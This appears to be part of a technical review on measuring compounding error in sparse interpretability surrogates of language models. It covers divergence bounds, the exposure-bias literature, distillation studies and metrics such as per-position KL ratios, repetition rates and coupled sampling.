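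The inequalities seem so pessimistic because they allow for the worst case. An average KL of 0.002 nats may not be negligible, and a reader who ignores the inequalities could miss this. Researchers can make the average less ambiguous by also measuring KL separately at tokens that carry an answer.

Averaging over prompts can also make a surrogate look worse than it is. If it matches the original perfectly on 99% of prompts and accumulates 40 nats on each of the others, the average total is again 0.4. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to 0.45, but the true value is only about 0.01. The measurement may also miss a rare failure, since a sample of 200 texts has an 82% chance of containing no example of a failure that affects one text in 1,000.

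### Learning without a penalty for length

The chain rule applies to any existing surrogate, regardless of its training. It does not establish whether training on next-token predictions will produce a surrogate with a small divergence over whole texts. Foster and colleagues prove that such training can do so, and that the guarantee need not get worse as texts get longer.

They measure divergence by the squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$, which is at most 2 and never exceeds the KL. The learner has a finite class of $N$ models to choose from and sees $n$ texts sampled from the expert. It chooses the model with the lowest log loss, the usual next-token training loss. If the class contains the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

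$$D_H^2(P,Q) \le \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon doesn't appear in this bound because minimising the summed log loss maximises the probability of whole texts, so the learner estimates the distribution over texts directly. Versions of the theorem cover infinite classes, including some with continuous parameters.

The performance guarantee depends on whether the expert is deterministic (for a language model, greedy decoding) or random (sampling). Let $R$ be the largest total reward a text can earn. If the expert is deterministic, the learner's expected reward is at most $4RD_H^2$ below the expert's. With a million candidate models, 95% confidence and a single score between 0 and 1 per text, about 2,800 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05, whether the texts have 20 tokens or 2,000. If every token earns a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$, so the required number of demonstrations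 grows linearly with text length.

For a random expert, the main term is $\sqrt{6\sigma^2D_H^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices change its expected reward. Halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations, versus twice as many for a deterministic expert. If each text gets one score, the bound still does not depend explicitly on length. If every token gets a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this in the worst case, even one that can query the expert during training. The number grows linearly again if no single token changes the expert's expected later reward by more than a fixed amount.

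Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. When they trained networks to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, the loss in normalised reward stayed roughly constant or fell as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. A small transformer that had to close brackets in the right order did get worse with length, although it had the same architecture as its expert. They attribute this to experts for longer sequences being harder to learn, and cite those experts' larger weights as evidence. This is plausible, but weight size is only an indirect measure of difficulty.

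### Why the guarantee doesn't cover sparse surrogates

The theorem's most important assumption is realizability, meaning that the learner's class contains the expert. For a spliced surrogate, the class consists of every model we can get by changing the transcoder's or SAE's parameters while keeping the replacement sparse and the rest of the network fixed. The original model is in this class only if some sparse replacement reproduces its activations exactly.

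Sparsity makes an exact surrogate unlikely. A transcoder has the same mathematical form as an MLP with ReLU neurons, so if it were at least as wide as such an MLP and could use all its features at once, it could copy the weights and match the MLP perfectly, but it would be no easier to interpret. A limit of, say, 50 active features per token rules out this copy. Researchers hope that some other sparse solution comes close, but published surrogates still have nonzero errors even after long training, which suggests that none is exact.

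Usual practice also differs from the theorem in that researchers mostly train replacements on corpus text instead of samples from the original, and mostly minimise reconstruction error instead of log loss. They could change both. The learner does use the same parameters at every position, as the theorem assumes, and this keeps the size of the class from growing with the length of the text.

The argument needs realizability only to show that training makes $D_H^2$ small. The inequalities that convert $D_H^2$ into lost reward hold for any two models, so a researcher can apply them to a measured divergence between an imperfect surrogate and its original.

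### When no model in the class is exact

A class that doesn't contain the expert is misspecified. The best we can hope for is then a surrogate about as good as the best one in the class:

$$D_H^2(P,\hat Q) \le C\cdot\min_{Q}D_H^2(P,Q) + \text{sampling error}$$

where $\hat Q$ is the surrogate that training selects. Under realizability the minimum is zero and $C$ doesn't matter. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for log loss under misspecification, $C$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and that more data does not remove this factor. It also grows with $\ln W$, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and a candidate model's.

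This happens even without exposure bias. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example in which no token depends on earlier ones. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and each token is either 0 or 1. For texts of 400 tokens, the example works as follows:

- On a common prompt, which makes up 399 of every 400, the target writes fair coin flips. The model gives a 1 the logit $\theta/20$, so it is exactly right when $\theta=0$.
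- On a rare prompt, the target writes only ones. The model gives a 1 the logit $\theta$, so even at $\theta=1$ each token has a probability of only 73%.

Here is how the two extreme settings compare:

| $\theta$ | KL per text | KL per token | Total variation from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.0011 | about 0.20 |

Log loss selects $\theta=1$. The rare prompt occurs only once in 400 texts, but each time it adds a penalty at all 400 tokens. Reducing that penalty introduces a small bias on every token of the common prompt, which becomes easy to detect over 400 tokens. The selected model is about 80 times further from the target in total variation than the alternative.

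Both KL values in the example are exact and obey Pinsker's inequality, but ranking the two models by KL gives the wrong order for most purposes. Two surrogates with per-token KLs of 0.0011 and 0.0017 could differ in this way, and only a measure such as total variation, or a comparison by type of prompt, would reveal it.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a better training objective could in principle avoid the factor of $T$. A method that compares the probabilities of whole texts under pairs of candidate models keeps $C$ constant, but it takes too much computation to run on large model classes. They also show that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can always do better than a factor proportional to $T$. That proof uses models with separate parameters at each position and a minimum error of $2^{-T}$, which is too small to matter in practice, so the limit may be less severe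 for realistic errors.

In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues narrowed the gap between what is possible and what can be done efficiently, with a polynomial-time algorithm whose factor is of order $\sqrt T$, or of order $d$ if the model has $d$ parameters and $d$ is smaller than $\sqrt T$. The algorithm gives less weight to texts that would change the parameters unusually much, and keeps a little of the ordinary log loss. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt T$ for models of every size, assuming, as is standard in complexity theory, that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve all NP problems.

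Suppose the best surrogate in a class has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from the original, which limits total variation to 0.01. Leaving out constants, a factor of 200 on the squared distance at 200 tokens would raise that limit to 0.14, while a factor of $\sqrt{200}$ would raise it to 0.04. The penalty can be even smaller, because the algorithm's guarantee applies the factor of $\sqrt T$ only to the part of each text's probability under the original that exceeds twice its probability under the best surrogate. If the best surrogate gives every text at least half of its probability under the original, the factor disappears.

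The square-root result applies to "proper" learners, which must return a model from the class. This restriction suits interpretability, where the goal is to obtain a sparse surrogate. However, the theorem covers only models with two possible tokens, a fixed set of input features, and a logit that is linear in the parameters. Transcoders learn their features and act inside a deep network, so neither the algorithm nor the limit applies to them directly.

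Surrogates can avoid part of the penalty because the original model's full next-token probabilities are available. Rohatgi and colleagues show that mixing these probabilities into the training loss removes the dependence on $W$. Mixing at the level of whole texts also removes the factor of $T$, but nobody knows how to optimise the resulting loss efficiently. Their proof that efficient algorithms must incur a penalty does not cover learners with access to the expert's probabilities.

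## What text-generation research found about exposure bias

The bounds on compounding error describe worst cases, so they don't show how quickly errors build up in practice. Text-generation researchers have argued about this for a decade. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, a training method that mixes a model's own predictions into its contexts. In 2016 Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias and, according to Arora and colleagues, suggested that it might make errors accumulate.

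Many remedies followed, most of them based on reinforcement learning or on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce text that a second can't distinguish from real text. But later comparisons found that text GANs did no better than models trained with ordinary next-token prediction, and sometimes did worse. This made some researchers doubt that exposure bias was a serious problem.

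### Continuing real and generated text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made one of the first direct measurements of exposure bias in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They reasoned that if a model's own text makes what it writes next worse, replacing that text with human text should make its next words much better. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it a 20-token prompt, followed by 20 to 60 tokens of either real text or the model's own output, and had it write 20 more.

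They scored these continuations with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with reference texts, and four other automatic measures of quality and diversity. They divided the score after real text by the score after generated text, so a ratio above 1 indicates exposure bias. All the ratios lay between 0.998 and 1.008. One diversity measure rose from 1.002 to 1.008 as the preceding text got longer, but the others showed no trend. An older kind of network, an LSTM, gave similar results, as did preceding texts of 80 or 100 tokens.

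Human raters also saw little difference. On a 0-to-5 scale, they rated continuations of real text 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for consistency with the context. Neither gap grew steadily with length. The consistency gap may overstate the problem, since it is harder to be consistent with a context that already contains mistakes.

A continuation can have a high BLEU score without following from its context, because the reference texts come from many different articles. He and colleagues therefore ran a second test, closer to the surrogate case. They treated a trained 16-layer model as the source of all "real" text and trained a 4-layer model on samples from it, so they could compute both models' next-token distributions in any context. They then divided the average divergence between the two distributions on the small model's text by the average on the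 large model's text. The ratio was 1.001 to 1.010 with total variation and 1.011 to 1.027 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that has an upper limit. Neither ratio increased with length.

These ratios are low because the small model was about as inaccurate on its own text as on the large model's, not because it was a good copy. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of its average loss) was 84, compared with 24 for the large model, which is a difference in average loss of about 1.25 nats per token.

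Much worse contexts did cause harm. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the preceding text, the Jensen-Shannon ratio rose to about 1.88. But if the model first wrote some more text after the shuffled words, what it wrote next was much less damaged. The researchers call this self-recovery and suspect that it keeps errors from accumulating. The paper's 2021 revision has the term in its title.

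### Adding up error over a whole text

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a measure taken from imitation learning. They let the tested model $q$ generate freely and add up its per-token KL from a reference model $p$ over the first $l$ tokens. Then they compare this sum with the corresponding sum on text that the reference model generated:

$$\text{excess error}(l) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim q}\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]}{\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim p}\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]} - 1$$

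If the average KL is 0.2 nats on the reference model's text and 0.5 nats on the tested model's own text, the excess error is 150%. It is zero if the tested model is equally inaccurate on both texts.

Arora and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103 as a stand-in for human writers, the ideal reference, because nobody can compute a human's probability distribution over the next word. They tested the small GPT-2 without this fine-tuning on 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens, generating texts of up to 512 tokens. The last column gives the share of four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones, which is 0.03 in human text.

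| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five most probable texts so far) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the most probable tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2, which flattens the distribution | 25% | 0.16 |

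Errors accumulated, but Arora and colleagues' description of the growth as near-quadratic seems too strong. They found that the excess error grows roughly linearly with length, which gives the total error a quadratic part. But if we take the 61% for greedy decoding as the value at 512 tokens, doubling the length from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for no accumulation and 4 for quadratic growth. The total at 512 tokens was 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, whereas the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound allows 512 times.

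The table also shows why perplexity doesn't measure this effect. Perplexity is computed with teacher forcing, so this GPT-2 has a perplexity of 37.5 on WikiText-103 whichever decoding method it uses, although its excess error ranges from 25% to 70% depending on the method. Across texts of different lengths, Arora and colleagues found that log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on the reference model's text, but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own text. The first correlation is almost guaranteed, because the two quantities differ by little more than a constant. Any teacher-forced score of a surrogate on fixed text will also be the same whichever decoding method the surrogate uses.

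Arora and colleagues' claim that accumulated error makes the text bad is less certain. Decoding methods with a lower excess error mostly produced less repetition, but greedy decoding might enter loops for some other reason, and the two models might then disagree inside the loops. A low excess error also doesn't show that a text resembles the reference model's. Sampling at temperature 1.2 gave the lowest excess error, but it produces unlikely words more often than the reference model would.

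### Whether the results conflict

He and colleagues' second test is almost the same as Arora and colleagues' excess error. Both compare a model's disagreement with a reference on two sets of contexts, but the first looks at one position at a time and the second adds up all positions so far. With ordinary sampling, He and colleagues found an excess of 1 to 3% using their Jensen-Shannon measure, while Arora and colleagues found 39% using theirs.

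Context length explains part of the gap, since He and colleagues' contexts had at most about 100 tokens. If the excess error in the GPT-2 experiment grew linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, the total excess over the first 60 tokens would be about 5%, and the excess at the 60th token alone would be about 9%. This is much closer to He and colleagues' result but still several times larger.

The choice of divergence probably accounts for some of the rest, because a few very bad positions can dominate the average KL divergence but not the average total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence.

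The choice of models also matters. He et al. trained their small model on samples from its reference model, but Arora et al. tested a GPT-2 that, unlike its reference model, had not been fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Its text could drift from an encyclopedic style towards that of other web pages, where the two models' predictions might differ for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. The fine-tuned reference model is also a doubtful stand-in for human writers on such text.

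Finally, He and colleagues never tested greedy decoding or beam search, which gave the largest excess errors in Arora and colleagues' experiment. Both groups could therefore be right about what they measured. Exposure bias was barely detectable in short sampled texts and noticeable in long texts, especially with greedy decoding, but the error was still far below the worst case.

### Generalization and other causes

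Schmidt argues that exposure bias is a failure of generalization. A model with enough capacity could match its training distribution exactly by teacher forcing alone, and conditioning on its own text would then cause no problem. If a real model generates badly, it has failed to generalize to contexts its training data didn't contain. In his view, researchers who blame exposure bias are judging the text by some standard other than likelihood, usually without stating it. Training on altered contexts may help because it acts as regularization, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely.

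Schmidt also explains why likelihood on a test set can't show whether a model tends to generate sensible new sentences or malformed ones. If a sentence isn't in the test set, any probability the model assigns to it is lost to the sentences that are, so sensible and malformed sentences lower the test score in the same way.

His argument about capacity doesn't apply to sparse surrogates, which probably can't match the original model exactly. His diagnosis is still useful, because a transcoder that is accurate on corpus text may not be accurate on activations from other kinds of text.

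Text can also get worse towards the end for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. Machine translation researchers had noticed that the second half of a translated sentence is often less accurate than the first, and they usually blamed the feedback of errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* by training some models to write sentences from left to right and others from right to left. If feedback were the main cause, the half written later should be worse in both cases.

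They also ran each model with the reference translation as context, which removes the feedback. These are their BLEU scores for translation from English into Chinese:

| Writing order | Half of the sentence | Own context | Reference context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Left (written first) | 7.41 | 9.11 | 1.70 |
| Left to right | Right (written second) | 5.91 | 8.55 | 2.64 |
| Right to left | Right (written first) | 5.77 | 7.54 | 1.77 |
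| Right to left | Left (written second) | 7.01 | 9.83 | 2.82 |

The left half was better whichever half the model wrote first, so feedback can't be the main reason for the difference. Wu and colleagues found the same for German and English, but in Japanese the right half was better in either order. They attribute this to sentence structure, because English usually puts the main subject early and adds modifiers after it, while Japanese puts modifiers first.

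But feedback did have an effect. The reference context helped the half that the model generated second more than the half it generated first, in all three language pairs and both directions. These gains probably overstate the harm from feedback, since BLEU penalises valid translations that are worded differently from the reference, and the reference context steers the model back to the expected wording. For a surrogate, a decline in quality or agreement over a long text isn't enough to show compounding error, because some parts may simply be harder to predict.

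### Newer evidence from distilled models

GPT-2 and the models in the other experiments are old, and current models are much better at producing long, coherent text. More recent evidence comes from distillation, where a student model's errors are defined relative to its teacher, much as a surrogate's are defined relative to the original model.

*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) uses Arora and colleagues' measure with the teacher as the reference model, and plots the excess error of distilled students against the length of the generated text. Excess error was significantly lower for students that had also learned to match the teacher's intermediate layers, which Dhakal and colleagues convert into next-token predictions with the model's output matrix. This is encouraging for transcoders that learn to reproduce the output of each MLP. But training can adjust all of a student's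 weights, and usually only the replacements in a spliced surrogate.

Other work on distillation shows that a student model can have a better teacher-forced score but behave worse when generating text. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as the student's average KL on its own contexts minus its average KL on the teacher's. They compared students trained only on the teacher's full next-token distributions with students whose training also gave some weight to single tokens sampled from the teacher.

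The mixture made the students fit the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but it reduced exposure bias enough that the total error on the students' own text still fell. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from the Qwen2.5 family, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 51.9% to 53.6%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama and Gemma models. Choosing between these students by their KL on the teacher's text would have meant picking the worse one.

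They explain the result by dividing a text into positions where the next token must be exact, such as an operator in a calculation, and positions where several tokens would be acceptable. To measure how sensitive a position is, they force one token there, let the teacher continue, and record how much the student's disagreement with the teacher increases in the contexts that follow. This resembles the definition of recoverability, but the harm it measures is the student's own inaccuracy. Training on sampled tokens makes the student more decisive, which helps where a wrong token would do lasting damage, but training on the full distribution is better where many tokens are acceptable.

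Wang and colleagues could compute this sensitivity exactly only in small artificial domains, with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and texts of 35 to 47 tokens. In these domains, adding the sampled tokens reduced exposure bias from 0.17 to 0.05 in dialogue, from 0.15 to 0.03 in mathematics and from 0.08 to 0.03 in code. The mathematics and code results slightly overstate the benefit, because they chose the mixture by its exposure bias on validation data. The teacher's confidence also strongly predicted sensitivity, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.97, but they had designed the teacher to be confident at the high-stakes positions, so the correlation may be weaker in real text.

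More decisive students had less exposure bias in these experiments, but GPT-2 had more with greedy decoding, the most decisive method. The type of text may explain the difference. In a calculation, the most probable token is usually right, and a random alternative can ruin the answer. In an open-ended article, always choosing the most probable token can make a weak model repeat itself. So we shouldn't assume that a surrogate will be more faithful with greedy decoding than with sampling, or the reverse.

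Generated text can also be fluent and still lead away from where the original text was going. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, point out that tests of exposure bias usually score a continuation that the model has adapted to its own earlier text. They instead let a model write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text, and then returned to the original human continuation. For comparison, they put 32 random tokens in the same place. These are the losses of GPT-2-medium, averaged over 20,000 positions:

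| Inserted text | Average loss on the inserted tokens | Rise in loss on the next human token |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Sampled from the model | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Greedy output of the model | 1.2 | 9.6 |

The model predicted its own greedy text best, but its predictions of the next human-written token were worst after that text. Even random tokens harmed these predictions less. The ordering was the same for SmolLM2, a newer small model.

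After 32 fluent tokens of its own, the model assigns high probability to continuations of its sentence, so a human sentence that resumes in the middle is bound to get a low probability. The result therefore doesn't mean that generated text is a worse basis for further writing than random text. It does show how a model can change direction without any visible loss of quality. If a model starts to describe the wrong battle in an article on military history, the rest of its text may still be fluent and consistent with that mistake. The error would barely affect He and colleagues' quality ratings, since the raters judged quality without reference to the context.

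### Applying the findings to surrogates

A spliced surrogate is compared with the original model rather than with human text. This removes the main weakness of Arora and colleagues' experiment, which had only a stand-in for its ideal reference. Human ratings and BLEU scores also become less relevant, because they don't measure whether a surrogate matches the original. The most relevant results therefore come from He and colleagues' second test and the distillation experiments, which compare two models' distributions.

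Self-recovery can mean that the surrogate's text becomes sensible again after a mistake. It can also mean that the surrogate again predicts what the original model would predict in the same context, and only this restores fidelity.

A surrogate with only one MLP replaced probably keeps much of the original model's ability to recover from a strange context. This is much less certain when all the MLPs are replaced. Recovery may depend on computations in those MLPs that rarely matter on ordinary text, and a transcoder with a limited number of active features could omit them with little effect on its average score.

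The replacement may also never have been trained on such contexts. Researchers usually train SAEs and transcoders on activations from a corpus, which contains few loops and few half-finished calculations containing errors. The original model may have been trained on much more of its own text. Dhakal and colleagues note that reinforcement learning trains models on tokens they generated themselves, which reduces exposure bias. A reasoning model trained this way could be good at recovering from its own mistakes, while a transcoder trained on web pages would have had few examples of how its MLP contributes to that recovery.

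Surrogates also lack a form of protection that He and colleagues believe ordinary language models have. They argue that next-token training is unlikely to produce a model that often writes a context it handles badly. If a model handles context B better than context A, B was probably more common in the training data, so the model would also write B more often. Suppose instead that the original model begins a text with A or B equally often, but its surrogate begins with A 90% of the time. If the total variation distance between the two is 0.4 after A and zero after B, it averages 0.2 on the original's contexts and 0.36 on the surrogate's, a ratio of 1.8.

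This argument doesn't apply to a transcoder that learns only to reproduce activations. A small reconstruction error might raise A's logit and make the surrogate more likely to choose it, regardless of how often A occurred in the training data. Nothing then prevents the surrogate from drifting towards contexts that its replacements handle badly. The low ratios that He and colleagues found for ordinary language models are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate's ratio will be low.

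Even a ratio of 1 would not show that a surrogate is faithful. He and colleagues mention a model that ignores its context and draws every word from the same distribution. It can't suffer from exposure bias, because its earlier words don't affect its later ones, but it is a very poor language model. A surrogate that disagrees with the original at half of all positions, both on its own text and on the original's, has an excess error of zero. The excess error is therefore informative only alongside the error on the original's contexts.

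## Measuring fidelity on generated text

To find out whether a surrogate drifts, researchers have to let it write and then check its predictions against the original's on what it wrote. The same check on text from the original model gives the baseline. In order, the steps are:

1. Choose prompts, decoding settings and a maximum length that match the planned experiment. If the surrogate will write 4,000-token solutions at a temperature of 0.6, a test on 200-token greedy answers is little use.
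2. Sample several texts per prompt from each model. Every replacement stays active at every position, with no error terms.
3. Run both models over every text, including the texts they didn't write, and over corpus text of a similar kind and length. Store the next-token distributions.
4. At each position, compute the KL from the original to the surrogate, and average it separately over corpus contexts, the original's contexts and the surrogate's contexts.
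5. Score the texts themselves for repetition, stopping, length and task accuracy.

Most of these problems have already come up with ordinary language models. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared small "student" models with larger "teachers" by drawing 16 texts per prompt from each and computing the KL divergence in both directions. They sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, which keeps the KL finite. Greedy decoding and truncated methods such as top-p can make it infinite. If an experiment needs top-p, researchers can sample with it and compute the KL from the untruncated distributions. The per-token values then no longer add up to the divergence between whole texts, but they still show where the models disagree.

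In theory, reweighting the original's texts by how much more probable they are under the surrogate gives the same average as sampling from the surrogate, but a few texts with enormous weights dominate the reweighted estimate. When Zhan and colleagues tried the equivalent with a Gemma student and teacher, direct sampling on one set of open-ended prompts gave a divergence of 295 nats per text, while reweighting gave about $10^{11}$.

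Step 3 uses whole distributions because they give a much less noisy average than log-ratios of the sampled tokens alone. They needn't be stored in full. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) kept the original model's 64 most probable tokens and grouped the rest together, which typically lowered the KL by only 0.3%. The text she used was fixed and mostly written by the original. On the surrogate's text, keeping the top tokens of both models would be safer, since the surrogate's most probable token may not be among the original's top 64.

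KL also depends on the task. Zhan and colleagues' students had a per-token KL of 0.12 to 0.21 nats on mathematics and 0.50 to 1.09 on open-ended prompts. A surrogate's KL on chat answers therefore can't be compared directly with its KL on calculations, and the two sets of samples being compared should come from the same prompts.

### The ratio at each position

The most informative number is the KL on the surrogate's contexts divided by the KL on the original's contexts at the same position:

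$$r_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim Q}\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim P}\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\big]}$$

As before, $p$ and $q$ are the next-token distributions of the original and the surrogate, and $P$ and $Q$ are their distributions over texts. Excess error, the measure Arora and colleagues used on GPT-2, sums each KL over all positions before dividing. Reporting the KL separately at each position makes it easier to see where the errors begin.

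These figures are invented. They describe two surrogates, A and B, that have the same KL on corpus contexts and on the original's contexts:

| Position | Corpus | Original's contexts | A's own contexts | Ratio for A | B's own contexts | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
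| 4,000 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 5.0 |

The ratio always starts at 1, because the first token follows the same prompt whichever model writes it. A's ratio soon reaches 1.5 and stays there, so A is worse on its own text than on the original's, but stable. B's ratio keeps rising, which is the sign of compounding error. No teacher-forced test on the corpus or on the original's text could distinguish A from B.

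A's KL on its own contexts also more than doubles between position 1 and position 4,000. Most of the later rise occurs on the original's text too, so it comes from the length of the context and not from A's choice of tokens. The corpus column rises in the same way, which supports this reading. A researcher who plotted only the column for A's own contexts might suspect compounding.

KL at a single position is noisy, so one would average it over windows of perhaps 100 tokens and divide the averages, instead of averaging the ratios of individual texts. Texts also differ in length, so only the long ones are left by position 4,000. If the surrogate fails to stop on easy prompts, its late positions will come from easier problems than the original's. It helps to report how many texts remain in each window and to limit the late windows to prompts on which both models were still writing.

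A rising ratio can also reflect a change in the mix of tokens. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a reasoning model with a copy whose weights are stored in 3 bits, given the same preceding text. The KL was largest where the compressed copy generated words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest at mathematical and formatting tokens. The compressed copy also generated more of these hesitation words. If a surrogate does the same, its average KL will rise even if its KL has not risen for any kind of token. This is still drift, and a breakdown by token would show that it comes from extra hesitation words rather than, say, bad arithmetic.

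### Low KL in repetitive text

The ratio can be seriously misleading when a surrogate repeats itself. Once the surrogate has written the same sentence several times, the original model will often predict another repetition too, so the two models agree almost perfectly and the KL falls even though the text has become worthless.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, document this in students trained on their own text with a teacher's predictions as targets. One student got stuck repeating "You are a helpful assistant." Inside the loop, student and teacher ranked the same token first every time, and the median KL was 0.0004 nats. To measure the effect of repetition itself, Yu and colleagues built contexts that repeated units from real loops different numbers of times, then scored both models on the same tokens afterwards. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL by a factor of 63. The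 teacher's distribution also became more concentrated, giving increasing probability to the loop continuing.

Suppose that 90% of B's texts in the invented table had fallen into such loops by position 4,000, while the others still had a KL of 0.80 nats. The average KL would be about 0.08 nats and the ratio 0.5, so B would appear more faithful on its own text than on the original's.

When the original would also continue the loop, as in the "soup" example, the two models' predictions differ where the loop begins, perhaps thousands of positions earlier. We need to know whether the surrogate loops more often than the original does from the same prompts, and per-token KL is a poor way to find out.

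Long stretches of low KL seem to be common in text generated by student models. In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found at least one in more than 60% of the student texts they examined. Some are harmless, because two models also agree closely when they are both working through a correct calculation. In others, the student has made an early reasoning error and the teacher continues from it. Xin and colleagues detect these stretches by averaging the KL over a sliding window and checking whether several consecutive windows fall below a threshold. The same method could pick out passages of a surrogate's text for a person to read.

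Four other measures, each computed on both models' samples, catch most of what the KL misses.

**Repetition rate.** How well this measure separates generated text from human text depends heavily on the unit counted. Arora and colleagues report that 44% of the tokens in GPT-2's greedy text had already occurred in the previous 128 tokens, but so had 43% of the tokens in human text, since words like "the" recur constantly. Counting repeated four-token sequences, as in the earlier comparison of decoding methods, does separate the two. Yu and colleagues count eight-token sequences, which match by accident even less often.

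**Stopping rate and length.** A looping surrogate usually reaches the length limit. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 99.4% of a trained student's answers hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, compared with 2.1% of its teacher's. 38% of the student's answers were severely repetitive. Its accuracy still rose by 5.2 points, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have considered the training a modest success.

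Task accuracy should be measured separately, because a surrogate's text can be fluent, stop on time and still be wrong. Closeness to the original model doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. For each prompt, Zhan and colleagues compared a student model's correct and incorrect solutions by their divergence from the teacher. On one hard question-answering benchmark, the incorrect solution was closer to the teacher for up to 66% of prompts.

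A faithful surrogate should come close to the original's value on all of these measures. For example, if the original loops in 5% of its texts, the surrogate should loop in about 5% too.

### The first different token

Researchers can also measure how long the surrogate's text stays identical to the original's. With greedy decoding, this only requires having both models continue the same prompt and noting the position of the first token that differs. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) proposes this as a measure of damage in compressed models, on the grounds that perplexity misses small changes.

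One can find where the surrogate's greedy text first differs from the original's without generating any text from the surrogate. The two texts are the same up to that point, so it is enough to run the surrogate over the original's text and find the first position where it ranks a different token highest. This test is therefore a form of teacher forcing, and it doesn't measure what the surrogate does after the first difference.

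Exact agreement over a long text is too strict a test of fidelity. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) runs text generated greedily by Qwen3-8B through a copy of the model compressed to 5.7 bits per weight. The copy's top token differed at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. If that rate were constant, the first difference would come after about 53 tokens on average, although most users would regard the copy as the same model.

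With sampling, the position of the first difference means nothing unless the two models share their random numbers. Take the earlier example in which the original gives "cold", "hot" and "good" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Two identical copies of this model that sample independently will pick different tokens 58% of the time. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, avoid this by drawing one random number $G_w$ for each token in the vocabulary and using the same numbers for both models:

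$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_w\,\big[\ln p(w) + G_w\big]$$

If the $G_w$ come from a Gumbel distribution, each model samples from exactly its own probabilities, but similar models that share the $G_w$ tend to pick the same token, and identical ones always do. Surrogate A from the earlier example assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It picks a different token from the original model 10.9% of the time when they share the $G_w$, and 59% of the time when they sample independently.

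The lowest possible rate is the total variation, 0.1. Maximal coupling, which *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses to compare a base model with updated versions, reaches this minimum. Using the same Gumbel numbers for both models comes close, with a rate of at most $2\,\text{TV}/(1+\text{TV})$, and is easier because each model can run separately with the same seed. If total variation were 0.02 in every context, maximal coupling would put the first difference at the 50th token on average, and half of the texts would have diverged by the 35th.

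Total variation also seems to predict differences under greedy decoding. Felicio measured total variation and the share of positions at which the top-ranked token changed, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share divided by the total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. KL was less reliable. When she compared copies of different models on different texts, the copy with the lower KL had more changes in the top-ranked token in 11% of cases, while the copy with the lower total variation did in 1%. Nobody seems to have checked whether this relationship holds for sparse replacements, whose errors may be of a different kind.

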